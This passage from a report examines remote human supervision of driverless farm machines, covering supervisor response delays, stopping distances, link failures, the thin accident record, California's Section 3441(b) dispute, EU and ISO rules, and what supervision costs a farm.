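With several robots, the supervisor also has to choose which one to help first, and each trip changes the supervisor's distance to the others. Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, simulated this problem for small farm robots that travel between crop rows to measure plants. The field was a grid, and a robot could fail each time it entered a new square. The chance of failure was 1% to 20% for the least reliable robots and 0% to 15% for the most reliable. A failed robot waited until the supervisor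 reached it.

The researchers compared simple rules, such as going to the nearest failed robot, with a method that planned a route through several. The planner weighed the distance each robot was expected to cover after a rescue against the supervisor's travel time, and recalculated the route at every step. The table gives their results for six robots, in simulation steps, averaged over five fields with ten runs each.

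| Average steps, six robots | Least reliable | Middle | Most reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, planned route | 906 | 788 | 626 |
| Time to finish, nearest robot first | 929 | 826 | 662 |
| Supervisor's time away from base, planned route | 893 | 773 | 601 |

The supervisor was away from base for 96% to 99% of the job, so these six robots needed one person full time. Planning the supervisor's route shortened the job by only 3% to 5% compared with visiting the nearest robot first, while making the robots more reliable shortened it by 31%. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that planned routes left robots waiting longer for help than the nearest-first rule did. Planning saved time overall by giving priority to robots with the most ground left to cover.

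With the least reliable type of robot, increasing the fleet from four to nine cut the finishing time by only 22%, from 1,043 steps to 816, even though each robot had less than half as much ground to cover, because the supervisor had become the bottleneck. The simulated failure rates are far higher than a farmer would tolerate in a large tractor, so the results apply more to fleets of cheap robots that have to be freed by hand.

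### When every machine stops at once

The queue model assumes that tractors stop independently. But dust, rain or low sun can stop every machine in a field within minutes. If ten tractors send requests together and each answer takes two minutes, the last tractor waits 20 minutes and the average wait is 11 minutes, compared with 3.9 when they stop independently. Sharing operators between farms does not help if the farms all have the same weather.

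The best-documented case of such a backlog involves Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, where a power cut affected nearly a third of the city on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and contributed to congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

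Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Hours later, by evening, they were reaching more junctions where the traffic lights were out and sending more requests than the remote staff could handle.

Waymo's account gives the cause of the backlog but not its size. At a state regulators' conference in January 2026, the company repeated its explanation without saying how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City officials supplied some figures for the effect on emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. This doesn't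 measure how long a car waited for confirmation, but Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline answers as well, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. In its filing to the regulator, San Francisco also counted three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected a fire department response.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be enough when few cars need help at the same time. If all 43 needed help at once and each answer took an assumed 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 21 minutes for its answer.

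Waymo addressed the problem by reducing the need for requests rather than by answering them faster. Jain said the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One decision by the company replaces thousands of separate requests, but nobody then checks the individual junction.

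A farm control room could use a more cautious version of this idea. If dust stopped 40 tractors in one county, an operator could tell them all to wait an hour and try again. This would clear the queue without sending any tractor forward unseen, and the operator could spend the hour on tractors that had stopped for other reasons. Deere's tractors already do something similar individually, restarting without a request when the dust clears.

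## What does a slow answer do to safety?

A slow answer should not make a collision more likely if the tractor stops by itself and checks its surroundings again before it restarts. If the tractor depends on a person to stop it, even a fast answer comes too late. Delay can also cause less obvious harm, for example when a halted sprayer keeps leaking or a planter keeps working with an empty seed row.

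### Why a remote person cannot be the brake

A tractor travels some distance before its brakes take hold and some more while they slow it. If it moves at speed *v*, the brakes take hold after a delay *t*, and it then slows at a steady rate *a*, its stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Deere's 2022 tractor processed a camera frame about every third of a second, according to Vision Systems Design, and its cameras monitored roughly ten metres around it. Suppose it needs one second to capture a frame, recognise an obstacle and apply the brakes, and that it slows by 2 metres per second every second on loose soil. At 8 kilometres an hour, or 2.2 metres a second, it travels 2.2 metres before the brakes take hold and 1.2 metres while braking, just under 3.5 metres in total.

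A person walking towards the tractor at 1.4 metres a second would cover another three metres before the tractor stopped, which still leaves a margin. If wet ground halved the braking rate, its stopping distance would rise to 4.7 metres.

If the brakes had to wait for Deere's 23-second human review, the tractor would cover another 51 metres. The table also includes a person who only has to press a stop button and does so 2.5 seconds after a warning, about as fast as volunteers acknowledged warnings in the Manitoba sprayer experiment. Every figure includes the same one-second delay and braking rate.

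| Speed | Tractor brakes by itself | Person presses stop after 2.5 seconds | Brakes wait for a 23-second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h | 3.5 m | 9 m | 55 m |
| 19 km/h | 12 m | 25 m | 134 m |
| 22.5 km/h | 16 m | 32 m | 160 m |

At 8 kilometres an hour, even the person with the button has only a metre to spare, and any network delay would reduce that margin. That person would also have to react this quickly every time, all day.

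Automatic braking is also limited by camera range. Fierce Electronics' *John Deere posed actors in fields to train AI for self-driving tractors* gives a top speed of 14 miles an hour, or 22.5 kilometres an hour, for Deere's equipment. A tractor at that speed would need 16 metres to stop, six more than the 2022 cameras covered. Under these assumptions, the cameras' ten-metre range is enough only up to about 17 kilometres an hour, though a chisel plough normally works more slowly. Deere's second-generation tractor has a top speed of 19 kilometres an hour and a camera range of at least 25 metres, about twice the distance it would need to stop at that speed.

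Slow machines can use simpler protection. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) describes an orchard sprayer from the Californian company GUSS that moves at about two miles an hour. The formula gives a stopping distance of 1.1 metres at that speed. Lidar detects people and obstacles, and a bumper shuts off the engine and locks the brakes on contact. The sprayer also pauses within 30 feet of a special vest that the supervisor wears, but this feature does not protect passers-by. A company executive told Hampton that one person in a pickup can monitor up to eight sprayers. This is plausible only because the sprayers brake automatically in an emergency.

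### Is a stopped machine safe?

A stationary tractor can't run anyone over, so a slow answer mostly just delays the work if the ground is level, the implement is still and the valves are closed, but each of those conditions can fail.

On a slope, a tractor may not stay where it stopped. The Japanese agriculture ministry's safety guideline for self-driving farm machines, *農業機械の自動走行に関する安全性確保ガイドライン* (農林水産省, 2026), lists the hazard of a tractor losing power on a steep field, moving downhill and hitting someone. Brakes that hold without engine power can prevent this, but the ground may also give way. The ministry tells users not to run the machines where heavy rain or melting snow could make a field collapse, so a tractor that stops beside a soft bank during a storm should not stay there until morning.

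*農業機械の無人運転における安全確保等について* (Hachiya and Konya, 2026) describes how Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO) inspects robot tractors. When something enters the danger zone, both the tractor and its implement must stop. A rotary tiller that kept turning behind a halted tractor could injure anyone who came to investigate.

A stopped sprayer can also keep releasing chemical. Suppose a sprayer with a 12-metre boom applies 200 litres per hectare at 10 kilometres an hour, a flow of 40 litres a minute. If it halts but its main valve sticks open, 15 litres reach the ground in 23 seconds and 400 litres in ten minutes, all on one narrow strip. The machine should switch off the pump without waiting for approval, because the decision doesn't need a person's judgement.

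Fire is even more urgent. Dry chaff around a hot exhaust can ignite after the engine has stopped, and nobody is in the cab to smell smoke or use an extinguisher. Somebody has to get to the field, because a phone command can't put the fire out. Hachiya and Konya propose that safety assessments set a maximum time for a person to reach a machine in trouble and specify how to protect people nearby until then, for example with signals on the machine's exterior.

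A tractor that halts on a track can endanger people who have nothing to do with it. Quint Pottinger's tractor crosses between fields after he approves a picture of the way ahead. If it broke down halfway across, it could block an ambulance, much as stalled driverless taxis affected fire crews in San Francisco.

A stop can also bring people closer to the machine. *Risk Analysis, Safety Assurance Requirements, and Safety Evaluation Test* (Konya and Kikuchi, 2024) reports field trials in which people occasionally had to clear wet or flattened rice from robot combines to prevent clogging. People supplying seedlings to a robot transplanter risked falling or coming into contact with the machine, and sudden thunderstorms exposed them to lightning. The light that showed whether a machine was working by itself wasn't visible from some positions.

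A fast answer is more dangerous than a slow one if a remote operator approves a restart while somebody is clearing a blockage. Factories reduce this risk with a lockout, a physical lock that keeps a machine from starting until the person working on it removes the lock. Hachiya and Konya acknowledge they have not yet worked out such a procedure for the remotely supervised machines that NARO is developing.

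### Pressure to approve

Waiting can make a reviewer less careful, because everyone wants the machine to get back to work. In the earlier example of 1,000 stops, reviewers who wrongly approved 10% of real hazards instead of 5% let one more hazard through. If hurrying caused that extra mistake and saved 40 seconds per request, the tractors would gain 11 hours of work in total.

A manager would find the 11 hours in the work log. The extra wrong approval might cause no accident, since the tractor may stop again or the deer may leave. The manager could then easily conclude that the faster reviewers were better. A company encourages this mistake if it rewards short response times without testing its reviewers on known hazards. How strongly the pressure to answer quickly affects real farm reviewers is unknown.

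### When the picture is out of date

An approval is based on what was around the tractor when its cameras took the picture. If the approval takes 23 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second can cover 32 metres before it arrives. Someone who was well outside the ten metres that Deere's 2022 cameras monitored could therefore be standing in front of the tractor by then. If the approval takes four minutes, that person could have started 336 metres away.

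The tractor has to check again immediately before it moves, because the person may not appear in the picture at all, however carefully someone reviews it. The 2018 international standard for these machines includes such a check, according to *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022), a memo from California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA.

In NARO's inspection, the test of whether a tractor detects an obstacle when it starts is optional. Hachiya and Konya explain that users currently check by eye before starting. Relying on that check is reasonable when the user is at the edge of the field, but a farmer in bed can check only through the cameras.

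The tractor should also give people time to get out of the way. Someone standing in the middle of a 12-metre-wide implement's path has to walk six metres to get clear. That takes more than four seconds, so a horn that sounds one second before the tractor moves is too late for them.

Other machines can create a similar hazard. Konya and Kikuchi tested two robot combines working about ten metres apart, and the rear one started too soon, before the front one was moving steadily. A picture of clear ground ahead would not have shown whether the front combine was about to slow down.

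Hachiya and Konya describe a system NARO is developing in which the machine measures the time from sending an image to receiving the supervisor's command to continue, and stops automatically if that time exceeds a threshold. This protects a machine that is moving under remote supervision. For a halted tractor, the system could use a similar rule to reject an approval based on an old picture and send a new one. The phone could also request a new picture when the farmer opens the alert, so that a farmer who took three minutes to wake wouldn't be judging a three-minute-old scene.

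Permissions stored in a map can be wrong too. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes a 2019 factory accident involving an automated vehicle that moved tile pallets. Someone had changed its software to mark a previously excluded area as "free", and the vehicle put down a pallet there, pinning a worker against another pallet. A colleague tried the rear emergency stop, but it failed. On a farm, a detour that was clear on Monday may be blocked by a parked trailer on Friday, so a stored approval cannot replace a check by the machine's sensors.

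### Faults that do not stop the machine

A machine may keep running with a blocked nozzle or an empty seed row, so the damage grows until somebody responds. The affected area is the width of the fault multiplied by the machine's speed and the time the fault lasts. A 12-metre implement applying twice the intended dose at 10 kilometres an hour would overdose two hectares in ten minutes.

Many faults affect only part of the implement. If one of 24 nozzles blocks, ten minutes of further work leaves an untreated strip half a metre wide and 1.7 kilometres long, or about 830 square metres. Stopping for those ten minutes would avoid the gap but delay spraying on two hectares. Continuing usually makes sense, provided the machine records where the nozzle failed so the farmer can treat the strip later. A double dose of herbicide is different because the farmer can't remove it, so the machine should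 stop at once.

These calculations assume that the machine detects the fault immediately. Without a suitable sensor, it sends no alert, and the fault continues until someone notices. If someone checked the 12-metre sprayer every four hours, as Sabanto recommends for Pottinger's planter, and always found the fault, a fault that began at a random moment would go unnoticed for two hours on average. In that time, it would affect 24 hectares if it involved the whole boom, or one hectare if a single nozzle was blocked. Cutting the farmer's response time from ten minutes to one would then shorten the fault by only about 7%.

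Even a person watching live video may miss a fault. Panfilov's volunteers usually missed a blocked nozzle when only the video showed it. A flow sensor on each nozzle would probably prevent more damage than a faster response.

Some faults of this type also threaten people. Konya and Kikuchi describe a robot tractor that steered inadequately at the end of a row and nearly left the field. At 8 kilometres an hour, a tractor two metres from the boundary crosses it in less than a second, so the machine has to detect the deviation and stop itself, as it would for a person in its path.

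### When a person drives remotely

An operator steering remotely has to see the effect of one movement before making the next, so a delay that hardly matters when approving a detour can make driving difficult.

*Remotely controlled forwarder crane with VR can be operated despite delays*, from the Swedish forestry research institute Skogforsk, reports a test of this problem. Operators used the crane of a full-size prototype forwarder, a vehicle that carries logs out of a forest, to move two logs between marked places on the ground and in the load area. They worked both from the cabin and remotely with a virtual-reality headset.

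| Delay in remote control | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds, the system's minimum | Performance comparable to the cabin |
| 150 and 200 milliseconds | Comparable performance, but the crane sometimes felt "stuck" during quick adjustments |
| Between 200 and 600 milliseconds | At some point in this range, normal control became impossible |

The result is encouraging for remote work over a good connection. Skogforsk puts the usual delay on a 4G link at under 50 milliseconds, though cameras, computers and hydraulics add more. But the summary omits the number of operators and the size of the differences between conditions, and performance in a short, standard task is weak evidence of how operators would perform over a whole shift.

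The headset also distorted distance at times, making the crane seem to jump by one or two metres. An error that large could matter more than the delay when an operator is steering a wide implement past an irrigation pipe.

A tractor may tolerate more delay than a crane because it moves more predictably. At 8 kilometres an hour, it travels 44 centimetres during a 200-millisecond delay and 1.3 metres during a 600-millisecond delay. An operator can reduce those distances by driving more slowly. Drawing a route for the tractor to follow avoids more of the problem because the tractor then steers itself.

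In the vineyard simulation by Udekwe and colleagues, a much longer control delay made almost no difference to how long the work took. They compared a person on foot with a remotely operated robot at finding and treating diseased vines. The robot worked alone on easy vines, and a remote operator helped with those hidden by leaves. Each hidden vine took 50 seconds plus four seconds of control delay. With 30 diseased vines, the robot took about 48% longer than the person by the study's symmetric measure, which divides the difference by the average of the two times. Raising the delay from zero to eight seconds increased that figure only from 47.8% to 48.3%.

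Even if all 30 vines needed help, eight seconds for each would add only four minutes to a job of more than six hours. The model adds the delay once per vine, whereas a crane operator experiences it with every small correction. Udekwe and colleagues assumed the four seconds rather than measuring them, and their model covers neither obstacle avoidance nor lost connections. The model supports the claim that a few seconds of delay add little time to occasional tasks, but it can't show that driving with such a delay is safe.

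When the connection is poor, designers have to choose between a clear picture and a recent one. NARO's system lowers the image quality to keep the delay short, according to Hachiya and Konya. That helps an operator steer, but it makes a person in tall crops harder to recognise.

### What happens when the link fails

If the picture freezes while someone is driving remotely, the machine has to stop without waiting for a command. Under the Japanese ministry's guideline, manufacturers should make remotely supervised machines stop automatically when a lost or delayed signal makes supervision difficult. In road trials of NARO's system, the operator has to maintain a deliberate two-handed input, and the machine stops if the input ends.

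NARO also tests this function on robot tractors that a user supervises from the field. The tractor must stop when inspectors block the signal in a radio-shielded chamber, and again when they switch off the remote control. A machine needs some time to distinguish a lost link from a brief interruption. If a tractor moving at 8 kilometres an hour waits one second after losing the signal, it travels another 2.2 metres before it starts to brake.

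Losing the satellite position is a separate failure, because the machine can no longer locate the edge of the field. Berg describes an electric tractor from the Californian company Monarch that stops if its navigation signal is too weak or if dust or other conditions make its sensors fail. One of Konya and Kikuchi's combines stopped automatically when the ground station that corrected its satellite position ran low on battery.

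A tractor that brakes and steers by itself could in principle finish a row without a link to its supervisor. It would then avoid stopping in a dead spot where it can't send a request. But nobody could stop it remotely while the link is down, so whether to allow this depends on how well its sensors detect the hazards in that field.

A second connection makes the choice come up less often. NARO's system can switch between mobile networks and Wi-Fi, though its developers have left out satellite links for now because of the cost. They also plan to have a worker nearby with a wireless emergency stop to halt the machine when the remote supervisor cannot.

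### How thin is the accident record?

Well-documented injuries by driverless field machines are hard to find in English or Japanese records. This is weak evidence of safety, because few of the machines are in use and injury statistics have rarely identified them. Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explains in the presentation *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that there are no historical injury data for the new machines. American data systems have only recently changed to record incidents with farm robots.

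News searches can also mislead. SafetyNow's *Driverless Tractor Safety Fatality File* reprints a report that a "driverless tractor" killed a man in Kansas. The tractor was an Allis-Chalmers 190, a conventional model from decades before autonomous tractors, and "driverless" meant that nobody was in the seat.

When Monarch asked California to change its rule requiring a driver at the controls, it told Cal/OSHA that its tractors had worked autonomously for 590 hours and detected humans 40,498 times without injuring anyone. Berg judged the dataset too small to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator at the controls.

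A simple calculation supports him. If injuries occur at random at a steady rate, 590 hours without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one injury every 200 hours. A tractor that injured someone every 1,000 hours would be intolerably dangerous, but it would have a better than even chance of running for 590 hours without injuring anyone.

Showing that the machines cause no more deaths than ordinary farming would take far longer. *Harvest time can be dangerous for farmers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that 175 American farmers, ranchers and agricultural managers died at work in 2024, a rate of 19.4 per 100,000 full-time workers. At 2,000 hours per worker a year, this is about one death per ten million hours. Driverless machines would have to run for about 30 million hours without a death to show, with the same confidence, that their rate was no higher. The comparison is rough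 because farmers do many jobs besides driving machines.

The number of human detections is less reassuring than it looks because it doesn't show how many different people the tractors met, how close the tractors came to them, or how many people the cameras missed. When Cal/OSHA staff visited a trial in February 2022, they found that workers had been removed from the test field, although the trial was supposed to test whether the tractor could avoid them.

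The comparison should also include the risks of ordinary machines. In Japan, 242 people died in farm work in 2021, according to *「中間とりまとめ」の取組状況* (2023), a progress report from the agriculture ministry (農林水産省). Machinery was involved in about 70% of the deaths, and about half of those, roughly 85, happened when a machine overturned or fell. A machine with nobody on board could prevent many such deaths even if its supervisor sometimes answered slowly.

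Shutske recommends recording what machines encounter in the field, how their safety functions respond, and when they have close calls. Companies could then pool anonymous data from similar machines, such as tractors that use lidar during tillage. This would yield useful evidence much sooner than counting deaths.

Japan's guideline asks users to report accidents, safety-related faults and near misses to the maker or dealer, and asks the maker to pass the information to the ministry. It also asks makers of remotely supervised machines to save video, machine data and communication logs when something goes wrong. An investigator could use those records to work out how old the video image was when someone approved a restart.

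## What supervision does the law require, and what does it cost a farm?

California requires a person at the controls of almost every self-propelled farm machine while it moves. The European Union is about to accept a supervisor who works elsewhere and does not watch all the time. The difference affects a farm's budget because a small robot with a full-time supervisor can require more labour than the tractor it replaces. Neither set of rules limits how long the supervisor may take to answer a request.

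### A person within ten feet

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code, which dates from the 1970s, requires an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever a self-propelled machine is moving under its own power. The operator may ride somewhere other than the driver's seat if the controls for starting, accelerating, slowing and stopping are close by. Kernazitskas (2022) quotes the full text in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*.

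An operator may leave the machine only if a furrow guides it and it travels no faster than two miles an hour. The operator must also have a good view of the route and any workers nearby, and must stay within ten feet of the controls with nothing to climb over to reach them.

These limits imply a response time, although the rule doesn't state one. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, the operator covers ten feet in just over two seconds, while the machine moves about two metres. A farmer supervising by phone from another county can't meet the ten-foot condition, however quickly they respond.

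Section 3441(b) doesn't address whether a phone or laptop could count as "the vehicular controls", according to Kernazitskas, an engineer on the staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the state's safety rules. He found that the section's history doesn't address the question either, but he read the plain wording as requiring controls near an operator on the vehicle. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the rules, argued that the rules cover self-driving tractors even though they never mention such vehicles. The Board agreed with Cal/OSHA that the section "is not ambiguous as currently written".

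### The 4–3 vote against Monarch

In 2019, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a trade body, asked the Board to change the rule. The Board refused after Cal/OSHA found a lack of research on the machines' safety. In August 2021, Cal/OSHA granted the tractor maker Monarch a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to test a machine outside the normal rule. The variance covered two farms for up to five years. That December, Monarch also asked the Board to change the rule.

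According to Kernazitskas, the variance required the tractor to give a light and sound warning when it detected a worker between 16 and 33 feet away, slow down when the worker was between 7 and 16 feet away, and stop if anyone came closer.

Monarch proposed a similar seven-foot limit for the whole state. A manufacturer would first run its technology for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board, then for another 500 hours across all four seasons without one. In the second stage, the tractor would alert a remote operator on site whenever it detected an obstacle. The proposed wording did not specify how quickly the operator had to respond or what should happen if nobody did.

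Kernazitskas recommended an advisory committee, and Cal/OSHA recommended refusing the petition. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board voted four to three to refuse it on 16 June 2022, according to the transcript, *Public Meeting and Business Meeting* (2022). The two labour representatives and the members for occupational health and occupational safety voted to refuse. The two management representatives and the public member voted against refusal. The majority also declined to set up a committee until the variance had produced more data.

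### Labour's case

Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation told the Board that labour welcomed the sensors and automatic stops, but he objected to removing the driver. He argued that technology fails, sometimes for reasons nobody can identify, and that people have bad days too, so the safest arrangement has both a driver and safety devices, with each able to make up for the other.

Anne Katten of the CRLA Foundation, which advocates for rural workers, feared that a worker could fall in front of the tractor and the sensors would fail to register it because of a glitch, poor maintenance or a change in the terrain. She also said that a large tractor in the Midwest may be alone in a wheat field, whereas in a Californian vineyard pickers may be working in the next row. A food workers' union made the same point to the Board, and Agri-Pulse quotes the union's legislative director, Jassy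 Grewal, on the danger to workers "in front or behind the tractor".

Jake Winters of Monarch reported to the Board more than 1,300 hours of autonomous work and 131,758 detections of people, with no injuries or close calls. Even if the figures are complete, 1,300 hours without an injury rules out only injury rates above about one every 430 hours, with 95% confidence.

Dave Harrison, a labour representative on the Board, doubted they were complete. The two test farms were family businesses without a union, and he argued that immigrant workers there were among the least likely to report a problem. This objection is more serious than the one about the small sample, because more hours from the same farms would not answer it. He also noted that no worker had come forward to support the petition.

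Steiger's argument for two layers of protection is sound if the person can act in time. A driver in the cab can smell smoke and reach the brake without waiting for a phone network. But a person who only watches tends to lose concentration, as volunteers did in the Manitoba experiments, so they may be a weaker backup than the argument assumes.

### Growers' case

Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called the driverless tractor "the ultimate engineering control". An engineering control is a physical change that removes a workplace hazard, and safety officers prefer it to training or protective clothing. A driver who isn't on the tractor can't be crushed if it rolls over, or breathe in the pesticide it sprays. Praveen Penmetsa, then Monarch's chief executive, said growers wanted to move their drivers from riding the tractor to watching it, and that none had talked about cutting jobs.

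Growers also objected that the Board would not start on a regulation until the variance had ended. Winters pointed out that the variance would end only with a permanent variance, a new regulation or after five years, so in practice work on a regulation would have to wait until August 2026.

Stavros Vougloukas, who researches farm robots at the University of California, Davis, thought the variance was too restrictive, with only two sites. He also thought Monarch's proposed wording was too vague to ensure a minimum level of safety. Because rare failures would show up only after many machines had worked in many conditions for a long time, he proposed a task force that could write a template variance for other companies and revise its requirements as the data came in.

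Little was mostly worried about the driver, and Katten about everyone else in the field. If nobody else is there, most of Katten's objection no longer applies and Little's argument is at its strongest.

### Cal/OSHA's change of position

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA moved towards that middle ground with a memo allowing driverless farm vehicles as long as no workers are in the zone of danger, which Agri-Pulse describes as "essentially limiting robots to empty fields". Cal/OSHA's chief, Debra Lee, also recommended a committee to study machines that work near people. According to Agri-Pulse, Lee wanted the committee to look only at machines weighing less than 500 pounds, with less than 20 horsepower and a top speed of two miles an hour. Lee dismissed the Monarch trial because no workers had been in the fields while the tractors ran.

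The weight limit would have excluded even some small robots. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that six machines near Hopland treat vines with ultraviolet light at night to control mildew without spraying. Each weighs about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth the weight of a tractor with a spray rig.

It may be hard to say when a field is empty, and the same vineyard is an example. Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, considers the night work consistent with Cal/OSHA's position, though Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this. She also says a person in the field controls the robots. If that person is an employee close to the machines, the zone of danger may not be empty.

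A similar question would come up whenever a tractor stopped for an irrigation pipe and an employee walked out to move it. On a plain reading, the tractor could not restart by itself until the employee was clear. A remote supervisor would need some way of knowing that before approving the restart.

When the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board met in November 2024 to set up the committee, its members disagreed about where to begin. Harrison supported the weight limit because he didn't want a search for data to put employees at risk. Nola Kennedy, the public member, preferred to start with jobs that need few people beside the machine, such as spraying and tillage. A manufacturers' representative said that probably none of the equipment on a recent tour would have qualified under Lee's limits, according to the meeting transcript. The chair, Joe Alioto, concluded that the committee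 should be free to discuss machines of any size.

### Four options and no decision

The committee met three times, the last time in Salinas in August 2025. Agri-Pulse describes the four options that the Board's staff then drew up:

- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's rules for driverless cars.
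- Require Cal/OSHA to approve each kind of machine before companies sell it, and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
- Make no new rule for now, and leave companies to apply for variances.

Requiring a nearby observer would keep the supervision share at 100% throughout testing, unless one person could observe several machines. Growers and companies focused on the delay. Michael Miiller of the winegrape growers' association thought that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA and that manufacturers would update their systems every few years anyway. Connie Bowen, an investor, said that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) estimates that the staged process could have taken nearly a decade.

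Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers union wanted more information on incidents and near misses first. The safety specialist John Shutske and others suggested a final review of any model that would operate near people, combined with design standards, recordings of near misses, geofences and warnings to workers.

AEM reports that on 20 November 2025 the Board declined to vote on the plan and told the committee to find a faster one. Alioto was more cautious, calling the report purely informational and promising no decision soon.

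The committee does not seem to have met since August 2025. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still lists that meeting as the committee's last and the date of the next as undecided. The Mendocino Voice checked every Board agenda from January to August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment. Monarch, whose trial the Board had been waiting for, filed notices in November 2025 that it was laying off 97 workers.

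Farm groups also went to the legislature. California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026) describes a coalition lobbying the governor's office and legislative leaders early in the year. They agreed on wording that would have allowed the machines across the state and required reports on injuries, incidents and displaced workers. On 31 August 2026, legislators passed the bill that might have included this wording, but left it out. California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) attributes the omission to opposition from labour and calls California the only state with such a ban. In early September 2026, section 3441(b) was unchanged and the Board had given no notice of a new rule.

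Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that the two sides were at an impasse because unions wanted data from Californian farms that the law prevents anyone from collecting. This is largely true for machines working near people, but companies can still apply for variances, as the tractor-automation company Agtonomy did in January 2025. A tractor in an empty field could also record how often it stops and how long its requests wait for an answer. Those logs would provide the response times that nobody has published, though they wouldn't show whether the tractor can detect a fallen worker.

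### Supervision from elsewhere

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from January 2027. It defines a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts and give a few commands. This supervision need not be continuous. The machine must carry out its essential safety functions without constant human help, so it should not depend on the supervisor to stop it.

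The Regulation allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may give these commands only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The supervisor must receive enough information to know what the machine is doing, including alerts about dangers that need their attention.

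If a tractor stops at a pipe, approving a detour it has planned itself could plausibly count as starting it under these limits. Steering it past the pipe from a control room goes beyond supervision and would probably fall under the Regulation's separate requirements for remote control. A few still pictures may not be enough for either task, since they can't show movement.

The machine must also be unable to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. Read strictly, this would require a robot that loses its connection in a dead spot to stop there, even if it could finish the row safely.

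These requirements apply to how the manufacturer designs the machine. They don't oblige a farmer to respond within a set time, and national workplace law still governs how the farm uses the machine. The EU also approves tractors under a separate regulation, so the law is less clear for a driverless tractor than for a purpose-built field robot.

Manufacturers also work to an international standard, ISO 18497. Its 2018 edition required a machine to detect people, to enter a safe state when an obstacle came into its hazard zone, and to allow "adequate supervision by a local or remote operator". Kernazitskas notes that it gave principles rather than specific benchmarks, so manufacturers had to decide what was adequate. The 2024 edition has four parts, on general design, obstacle protection, operating zones, and testing, but none devoted to the supervisor's response.

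In 2021, Australian grain growers' and machinery groups published a code of practice for field machines with autonomous functions. The code relies on each farm to assess its own risks and plan for emergencies. This lets farmers consider whether a field is beside a school or 50 kilometres from the nearest house, but it also leaves them to work out how long a person may take to respond to a machine.

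| Rule | Where the supervisor must be | What the supervisor must see | What the supervisor must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general rule | On the machine, at the controls | Not specified | Start, accelerate, slow and stop; usually steer |
| California, furrow-guided machines up to 2 mph | Within ten feet of the controls | The route and any workers nearby | Reach the brake, throttle and any steering controls |
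| EU Machinery Regulation | Anywhere with a suitable view | The machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera | Stop, start, or move the machine to a safe position |
| ISO 18497, 2018 edition | On site or remote | Enough for "adequate" supervision | Stop and start autonomous work |

The closest thing to a maximum response time is a Japanese proposal, by Hachiya and Konya, that safety assessments should limit how long a person may take to reach a machine in trouble. That limit would cover the journey to the field. A limit on the time taken to answer a phone alert would be a separate rule, and a farm could meet either one without meeting the other.

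### When supervision costs more than driving

A rule that requires a person beside the machine sets the supervision share, the supervisor's time as a percentage of the machine's time in the field, at 100%. A team led by James Lowenberg-DeBoer, an agricultural economist at Harper Adams University in England, modelled farm income at shares of 10%, 50% and 100% on English wheat farms of different sizes. At 100%, the 66-hectare farm did worse with autonomous machines than with ordinary tractors.

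It may seem odd that a robot with a full-time supervisor should be worse than a tractor with a full-time driver. The reason is probably the size of the machine. A small robot spends more hours on each hectare, so somebody who stays with it also spends more hours there. The robot saves labour only if the supervision share is below

robot's work rate / driven tractor's work rate

Suppose a 66-hectare farm makes five passes over its land each year. If a driven tractor covers four hectares an hour and a small robot covers 1.5, the work would take the driver 82.5 hours and the robot 220. These rates, and a wage of £20 an hour, are assumptions.

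| Supervision share | Supervisor's hours a year | Labour cost compared with driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | £1,210 less |
| 37.5% | 82.5 | The same |
| 50% | 110 | £550 more |
| 100% | 220 | £2,750 more |

Slow answers lower the break-even point. If the robot stopped twice per working hour and waited ten minutes each time, its work rate would fall by a quarter and the break-even share would drop from 37.5% to 28%. To break even, the farmer would have to spend a smaller share of the robot's field time supervising it, even though it would stand idle more often.

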